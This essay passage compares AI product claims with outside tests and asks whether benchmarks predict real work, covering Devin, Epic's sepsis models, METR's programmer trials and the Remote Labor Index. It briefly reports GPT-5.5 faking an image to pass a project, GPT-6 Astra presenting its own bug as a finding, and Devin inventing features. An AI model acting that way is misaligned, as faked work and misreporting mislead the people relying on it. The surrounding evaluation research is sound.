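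The same announcement reported a much more modest benchmark result, with Devin solving 13.86% of a random quarter of SWE-bench, the set of GitHub problems from which SWE-bench Verified was later drawn. The best earlier system had solved 1.96% without help, or 4.80% when told which files to edit. Devin's score was a large advance on the benchmark, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven.

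Devin went on general sale in December 2024. Three members of Answer.AI, a research company that often tries out programming tools, spent a month giving it real work. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, list all 20 tasks with a verdict on each:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
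| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change existing code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

In one impressive success, Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, reading the technical documentation for both services on its own and guiding the user through the menus. The task took about an hour and needed only a few minutes of a person's time. But the team couldn't tell beforehand which tasks would work, and tasks that resembled the early successes failed. When asked to do something that a hosting service doesn't allow, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that the service lacked. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, gave up, and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

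A tool that fails unpredictably is less useful than its failure rate suggests, because its users have to check everything. If it failed only on known kinds of work, it would still be useful for the rest.

Wu had written that Devin "can autonomously find and fix bugs in codebases", but in Answer.AI's trial it succeeded on none of the nine tasks that involved existing code. Nine tasks is a small sample. Even if success had nothing to do with the kind of task, there would be about a one in seven chance that all of the trial's three successes fell outside that group.

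A developer at another company, Liquid AI, subscribed on the first day and gave Devin ten tasks. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one complete success, on the simplest task, and one partial success, for $212 in usage charges. Counting only complete successes, the two trials come to 4 out of 30, or 13%, close to the share that Cognition had reported on SWE-bench. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different, people graded the results instead of automated tests, and 4 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 5 to 30%. Still, a buyer who relied on the percentage instead of the job title would have had roughly the right expectations.

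Four months later the Liquid AI developer had changed his mind about the price. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) he compares a subscription to having three to five interns for each engineer and calls the $500 a month a good investment. But he writes that such tools still fail when a task becomes slightly more complex. His account doesn't show whether Devin had improved or he had learned which tasks to give it.

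By November 2025 thousands of companies used Devin, and developers had accepted hundreds of thousands of its proposed code changes, according to Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025). Amplifying, which tracks AI coding agents on GitHub, counted 83,590 of Devin's proposals between 24 August and 18 October 2026, of which developers had merged 58,822, or 70.4%. That rate isn't comparable with the earlier 15% success rate, because users now choose tasks that suit Devin and can correct its work before merging, and attempts that never reach a proposal aren't counted. The change is still large. "AI software engineer" was a poor description of Devin in 2024, but by 2026 many paying customers could at least recognise the product in it.

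### Accuracy measured on favourable data: Workado

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, has examined several claims about AI. One came from Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Its website advertised the tool from late 2022 to June 2024, at one point claiming 98.3% accuracy.

The number Workado advertised was real, but it came from a different task. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it did very well on academic text. Without running any tests of its own, Workado advertised that result to marketers and other writers, extended the claim to text by several other AI models, and said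 the training material had included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy there, on a mixture of human and AI writing, was 74.5%, about 24 percentage points below the advertised figure. The advertisement implied mistakes on fewer than 2 in 100 texts, but the students measured about 25 in 100, roughly fifteen times as many.

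The FTC also gives a lower figure, 53.2%, which is the share of AI-written texts that the detector recognised. This leaves out how it treated human writing, so the FTC overstates the case when it concludes that the detector did barely better than a coin toss. If the test was half human and half AI and both figures come from it, the detector must have classified about 96% of human texts correctly. It would then flag about 53 of 100 AI texts and 4 of 100 human ones, while a coin toss would flag about 50 of each. Such a detector misses almost half of AI texts, but the texts it flags are usually AI-written. The FTC's public announcement called 53% the "accuracy rate", which almost doubles the gap between claimed and measured accuracy.

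In August 2025 the FTC announced a final order that bars Workado from advertising how well such a product works without reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file yearly compliance reports. The case ended in a consent order, so no court weighed the evidence.

### Accuracy measured on favourable data: Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals provide the most careful comparisons between what a developer reported and what outsiders found. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for a large share of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes it scores the patient from 0 to 100, and it alerts the staff if the score is high.

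Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and reported an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts set to trigger at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%). Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught 18% of the cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Doctors had already caught most of the cases, and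 the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that the researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake. Epic had used billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to a patient. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order can count as a correct prediction without telling the doctor anything new.

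The sepsis model also performed poorly at other hospitals, though results varied. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model, covering more than 900,000 patients, and found a figure of 0.65. Across one network of nine hospitals, the figure ranged from 0.54, close to guessing, to 0.72, which was still below Epic's range.

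Patel and colleagues did the same for Epic's other main tools. Epic had published figures for five of them, which the table lists along with the sepsis model:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside studies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | −0.01 |
| A ward patient getting much worse | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
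| Death in the coming months | 0.89 | 0.76 | −0.13 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | −0.15 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | −0.11 to −0.18 |

Patel and colleagues say that Epic's tools for predicting sepsis, hospital readmission and death in the coming months clearly underperformed. They counted a tool as underperforming if Epic's interval did not overlap with theirs. This excluded the tool for missed appointments, because Epic published no interval for it, although its shortfall was five times that of the readmission tool. The two intervals for the readmission tool touch once rounded, and a loss of 0.03 would make little difference to most users.

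Some of these gaps come from using a tool on people unlike those it was made for. The tool that predicts deaths in the coming months scored 0.82 among more than 200,000 older adults in the south-eastern United States. It scored 0.73 and 0.71 among cancer patients in two other studies, perhaps because it is harder to rank patients by risk when all of them are gravely ill. These results don't show that Epic's figures were wrong for the hospitals where it measured them, but a hospital that bought the software because of those figures would, on average, have got less than it expected.

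### Claims that nobody had tested: DoNotPay

DoNotPay, an online subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and advertised that customers could sue anyone at the press of a button. Subscribers paid $36 every two months at the time of the FTC's case. The company's website also carried praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that compared the robot favourably with human lawyers, but a secondary-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's website that publishes young people's work.

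According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, when a customer wanted to sue for assault, the service asked only for a short phrase about the incident. It then produced a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. The company employed no lawyers to check the quality of its documents, and its staff had not tested most of its legal features for quality or accuracy.

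Unlike in the Workado case, there is no test result to compare with DoNotPay's advertising. The FTC didn't need one, because it charged that the claims were false or that the company had no evidence for them when it made them. An advertiser can break that rule even if its product works. The case shows that DoNotPay didn't know how good its robot lawyer was, but it gives much weaker evidence of the product's actual quality, mainly subscribers' complaints that it ignored important legal issues and produced unusable documents.

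Two other claims were easier to check. DoNotPay offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC alleges that the tool didn't do this. The company also advertised several features, including one for protecting a copyright, while they were unavailable to customers.

DoNotPay kept using the phrase "robot lawyer" in its advertising despite warnings. Its chief executive promised the State Bar of California in January 2022 that the company would drop the phrase, and in June 2023 the company told the bar it had. The FTC found the phrase still in use in app stores that November. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. According to the FTC, the final order of January 2025 requires the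 company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also prohibits the company from comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence.

### Products that did as much as their makers claimed, or more

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect users' feedback. OpenAI warned in the announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, and did not claim that it could replace a lawyer or an engineer. About ten days later, Sam Altman called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and advised people not to rely on it for anything important.

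About a million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million used it in January 2023. Popularity alone doesn't show that a product is capable, but there is some evidence that ChatGPT was. It met the five milestones, mentioned earlier, that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 had thought were years away. OpenAI knew more than those researchers when it described ChatGPT modestly, because they had not seen the product.

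OpenAI's warnings about ChatGPT were also accurate. In June 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT failed in the way OpenAI had warned, but it also did more than the company had promised. How much more can't be measured, because OpenAI hadn't given a figure. The company's later claims were less modest. Altman suggested that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, but OpenAI's ChatGPT agent struggled to attract users that year.

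Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022 and later told Wong and colleagues that the model's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. They tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so the model matched or exceeded Epic's range at all but one health system, where it fell 0.01 short. The old model, run silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so the improvement didn't come from an easier test.

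The result comes from four health systems that had each first adjusted the model to its own past patients, which answers the main criticism of the old version but requires data and staff. On Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour without having had a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. At a setting that catches 60% of the remaining cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flags have sepsis, so staff would still check four to eight patients for each true case.

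The figures above treat a whole hospital visit as one prediction, which counts as correct if the score rose high enough at any time before sepsis set in. A nurse looking at a score wants to know about the next few hours. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately, with a four-hour limit, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that many studies score sepsis models per patient, and concludes that most validations are incomplete. An outside test supported Epic's claim for the new version, but it was a test of per-visit accuracy, which matters less at the bedside.

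According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### No count of launches

Nobody seems to have listed AI launches as they happened and then checked whether each product matched its claims. The available record consists of cases that people remembered, sued over or investigated because something went wrong. It leaves out the launches that went as promised, so no one can use it to calculate how often AI companies overpromise.

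The review by Patel and colleagues comes nearest to an unbiased sample, because it covers Epic's main tools whether or not anyone had complained about them. Outside results were lower than Epic's for all six tools with a published figure, though the difference was trivial for two of them. But the review covers only one company in one industry, and Epic's models are much simpler than a chatbot. Patel and colleagues also note that hospitals with disappointing results may be less likely to publish them, so the true shortfall may be larger.

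A proper count of overpromises would also need a rule for which launch claims to score. Cognition's announcement of Devin contained a job title, a list of things it "can" do, a remark about freelance work and a benchmark score. The launch counts as an overpromise if the scorer picks the job title, but not if they pick the benchmark score, which was a fair guide to what early customers got.

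## Experiments on whether benchmark scores carry over to real work

Many benchmark scores overstate how well AI systems work for users, though Devin's did not. Since 2025, several groups have given AI systems the kind of work people are paid to do, or timed professionals using AI. Their results can be compared with what the scores led people to expect.

### How a high score can go with a disappointing product

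Benchmark makers need tasks that anyone can rerun and score the same way, so they choose problems that include everything needed to solve them. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* Even these benchmarks used well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Much office work consists of finding out what the client wants and which spreadsheet is current.

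A program usually grades the answers, and it can check only what someone wrote a check for. On programming benchmarks, it runs the software project's own tests, which may accept clumsy code or reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write these tests to validate a specific change, so a different but correct solution can fail them. Automatic grading can therefore overstate or understate a system's ability.

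A published benchmark record is the best score from many systems and settings, whereas a customer usually has one product with its default settings. Choosing the best score raises the record through luck alone. Suppose ten systems would each solve half of a large pool of problems, and each is tested on its own random 100 problems from that pool. Their scores will typically vary by about 5 points, and the best of the ten will average about 58%. Companies sometimes also train models towards a benchmark, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

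Failing a benchmark task loses one mark, but failures in real work can take up more of a user's time than the assistant saves. Suppose a job takes you 60 minutes, and briefing an assistant and checking its work takes 15. If the assistant succeeds 60% of the time, you have to do the job yourself the other 40%, so you spend 39 minutes on average. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the average is 63 minutes, which is longer than doing the job alone. The break-even success rate is the briefing and checking time divided by the time the job takes you, which is 25% here. For an expert who could do the same job in 20 minutes, it is 75%.

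### Reliability over many steps

Even a small error rate can make an assistant likely to fail at a long task. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, its chance of completing a task of n steps is 0.98ⁿ, or about 36% for 50 steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
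| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark of single steps raises the success rate on the 50-step task from 36% to 61%, so usefulness can improve a lot even when the benchmark looks saturated. The calculation underestimates systems that catch their own mistakes. An assistant that gets 98% of steps right at first, then notices and repairs half its errors, effectively succeeds on 99%.

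A system's time horizon depends on the success rate required. If a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour of work, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−λt). That chance is 50% at t = 0.693/λ and 80% at t = 0.223/λ, so the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. A system with a three-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 58 minutes at 80% and less than three minutes at 99%. METR's most quoted figure is the 50% horizon. METR fits a curve to each system's results instead of assuming a constant failure rate, so the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons varies.

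### METR's trial with experienced programmers

By early 2025, most experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, but their tasks or measures were questionable. One experiment, which found a 56% speed-up, had people write a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled a lot of the AI's training data. Others counted lines of code or proposed changes, which can increase with AI even if no more work gets done.

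Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided both problems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real problems they wanted to fix and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each problem. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

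The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They recorded their own times, including revisions after another developer had reviewed the code. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The table converts that result, and what people expected, into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
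| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers had just done the work themselves, yet they still believed that AI had saved them time. The machine learning experts, who came from leading AI laboratories and universities, expected too much of AI in this experiment, although their profession had underestimated its progress in mathematics. The economists also expected too much, and most of them were academics with no AI product to sell.

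The trial's tasks were also short enough that AI could sometimes complete them. METR (2025) had recently found that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. But at a 50% success rate, an assistant saves time only if briefing it and checking its work takes less than half as long as doing the job without it. Developers who know a project very well do the job quickly, which makes that condition harder to meet.

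The confidence interval for the added time ran from 2% to 39%, so the data only just exclude no effect. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the five were specific to this kind of work, and the researchers warned that the result did not show AI to be useless elsewhere or predict how later models would perform.

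### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' estimate is far from the 19% increase in the first trial.

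METR considers even these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the experiment records 18 hours either way and shows no benefit.

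The time measurements had also become unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Its data are only very weak evidence of the size of that increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for the missing tasks and people, and estimated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions deliberately tilted towards large gains.

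METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone receives the same fixed tasks. It could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from withholding tasks, but even more of those who like AI would probably refuse to join.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) directly measured the effect of automatic grading. METR took solutions that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's main code, reviewed 296 solutions from three projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

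Maintainers disagree about code, so METR also gave them 47 solutions by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of those. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model whose solutions they accepted 34% of the time scored 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some solutions that passed the tests were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke other code or did not fix the original problem. A forecaster could therefore have predicted a SWE-bench Verified score exactly and still greatly overestimated how much usable code it represented.

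The test graders rarely made the opposite error of rejecting valid work. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one.

METR's comparison put AI at a disadvantage in one respect, because the models had a single attempt while a human programmer can normally respond to a reviewer's objections. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The comparison also favored AI in one way, because the maintainers ignored the projects' usual requirement that new code come with its own tests.

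Automatic scores also rose faster than the maintainers' scores, by about 10 percentage points a year, though that difference could be due to chance. It shrank to about 4 points when METR counted only models that were the best available when released, and it reversed in one of the three projects. The newest model METR tested was from autumn 2025, so the study cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since.

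### The Remote Labor Index

Programming is unusually easy to grade automatically, and most paid computer work is not programming. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark from 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, video, product design and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Professionals had already completed each project, in a median of 11.5 hours and for a median price of $200.

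An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

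By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed about 16% of the freelance projects in the test. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. The earlier figure probably came from unfinished testing. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The 16.1% figure fits 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% fits 38 out of 240.

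Part of the improvement came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety now gives each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. It limits spending to $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every attempt, each accepted project would cost about $950, because most attempts fail. The professionals charged $633 on average. Actual spending was lower on many projects, so the true cost per success may be lower.

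The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge was far too lenient on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while they accepted 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model was badly malformed, which was visible only to someone who opened it. The judge still ranked the models in almost the right order, so automatic grading might show which system is better while greatly overstating how good it is.

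Time horizons measured on software tasks did not carry over to these freelance projects. AI succeeded about as often on projects that took the professionals a long time as on short ones. For example, the models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours.

Even this benchmark is simpler than freelance work, since its makers excluded projects that involved talking to the client. It may also be stricter, because a second professional would not always match the first one's work. METR's maintainers similarly rejected a third of the human code that their projects had once accepted. A human-level score could therefore be well below 100%.

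### Whether usefulness grows more slowly

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI models are becoming impressive much faster than they are becoming useful. The experiments support his view that AI at any given time is less useful than you would expect from its benchmark scores, but they give much less support to the idea that its usefulness grows slowly.

Usefulness seems to lag when progress is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured in log-odds. The best FrontierMath score rose from 19% to 94% in seventeen months, or more than 4 points a month, while the Remote Labor Index rose by 13 points in about eight months, or less than 2 a month. In log-odds, both rose by about 0.25 a month, so AI's freelance work improved as fast as its mathematics but started much lower. If that pace continued, the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index would reach 50% around the start of 2027.

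That calculation is fragile because it starts from only six successes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%, and because some of the gain came from bigger budgets and better tools. METR's merge comparison is weak evidence in the other direction. METR's two trials suggest that a slowdown became a probable speed-up in about a year.

The leading companies' revenue at the end of 2025 also counts against Patel, since it was nearly twice what forecasters had expected. But revenue reflects what customers believe a product is worth. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down, and a company with the same belief would have kept paying for it.

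Economy-wide figures fit Patel's remark better. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, and as of May 2026 seven showed no evidence of it. Such figures can lag for reasons other than AI's abilities, such as how fast firms reorganise, so they are a poor test of the models.

### The newest models on Epoch AI's own work

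In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his job over to AI. It failed every task he set, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI then ran a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues.

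Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, meeting 65% of those standards on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI had done 65% of the work, because all of the tasks would have needed revision or a fresh start, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, it included far too much information.

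In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next generation of models. Again, none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of them led Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, above what the earlier trend predicted, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

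The clearest gap to have closed is a small one, in making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Dropping finished tasks makes the average score understate progress. AI tools probably no longer slow experienced programmers down either, although METR can't say how much they now speed them up. On freelance projects, the best agent tested by July 2026 still did worse than the professional about five times in six.

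## Why forecasters expected too little

Forecasters only had to predict benchmark scores, which may mean little to customers, and most predicted too low. Some published their reasoning, and a few later worked out where it had gone wrong. The forecasts that turned out too high are a useful check on these explanations.

### Small scores on a percentage scale

The early part of an S-shaped curve looks flat when plotted in percentages. In August 2021, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. The Hypermind crowd forecast 12.7% for the following June, and the result was 50.3%. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, the crowd expected a rise of 0.67 (from −2.60 to −1.93), and the actual rise was 2.61 (to 0.01). A rise of 0.67 adds about 6 percentage points to a score of 6.9%, but 16 to a score of 50%.

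Todd says he made this mistake in his early forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, and much bigger than one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds the three jumps are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20, so he is roughly right. (The doubling rule fails higher up, since a rise of 0.71 takes 50% only to 67%.)

People can mistake small early gains on a benchmark for a lack of progress. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many people concluded that meaningful progress would take years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%.

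The Hypermind crowd, however, expected the score to climb by more points each year, forecasting 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the four Junes from 2022 to 2025. In log-odds the yearly rises were 0.67, 0.60, 0.53 and 0.88, which is fairly close to the steady climb that an S-curve implies. The crowd got the shape of the curve about right, but the rise it forecast for the first year was only about a quarter of the actual rise in log-odds. MATH was too new to have a trend, so forecasters had to estimate the slope from judgement or from other benchmarks. One precedent was LAMBADA, an earlier language test, on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. This was a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, almost the same as on MATH.

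### Experiments on exponential growth

Psychologists have long studied how badly people judge growth rates. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) model the result. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were αe^(βb). For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

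In the example series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so b is 1 and the correct forecast for 1980 is 22,026. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a person multiplies by only 1.22 a year and answers about 400. Someone looking at a graph would multiply by 1.04 and answer about 180.

Giving people a longer series does not help them extrapolate exponential growth, as the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* indicates. Warning them that people tend to underestimate such growth may not help either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants thought others would underestimate the growth in cases, then underestimated it themselves.

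Logarithmic graphs sometimes help people predict exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers guessed far too low on ordinary graphs. On logarithmic graphs, where growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line, their guesses were close for the slowest-growing epidemic but too low for faster ones.

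Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth in noisy data. The basic finding therefore does not depend on the classic experiment, which *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticises as flawed research that scientists kept citing during the pandemic.

The bias probably affects tournament forecasters less than it affected these volunteers. Timmers and Wagenaar gave their students 30 seconds a problem and told them not to use formal rules, whereas a forecaster can use a spreadsheet. Many respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey did extrapolate revenue exponentially, by a factor of two to three a year, but their forecasts were still too low because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. People also judge growth better when they see it as doubling times. METR usually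 describes growth in its time horizon that way, but the expert panel's forecasts for that measure were still too low.

### Base rates

Superforecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. This works well in geopolitics, where most feared wars and coups do not happen in any given year. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how the superforecaster Dan Mayland applied this habit to AI.

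One question was about the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and Mayland thought it was doubling each year, so he forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland thought it was higher than his because the experts had underrated the regulations and physical obstacles in each new city. He was cautious, but he still assumed exponential growth.

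The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Mayland reasoned that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average and that one had been solved. One solution in 700 problem-years implies about a 4% chance that one of the remaining six will be solved within five years. This base rate is too low because the institute that set the prizes chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the years before then could not contain any solutions. Counting from 2000 gives one solution in 25 years, or about 18% over five years. The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave about 20% for 2030.

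Mayland forecast 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said at the start of 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had to decide how far to trust a company leader, and he called forecasters "a bullshit filter, essentially". Panellists who gave high forecasts often cited Hassabis's remark, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Dismissing such claims was reasonable given Musk's record on self-driving cars, but the Navier–Stokes result came about twenty months after Hassabis spoke, from OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind.

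The question's resolution rules make these forecasts harder to judge. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027. A solution announced in September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028, so his forecast will almost certainly score well. Todd calls his own 7% for December 2027 "woefully off", but if he was answering the same question, it will resolve in his favour as well. Both men may score well without having foreseen how quickly AI's mathematical ability would improve.

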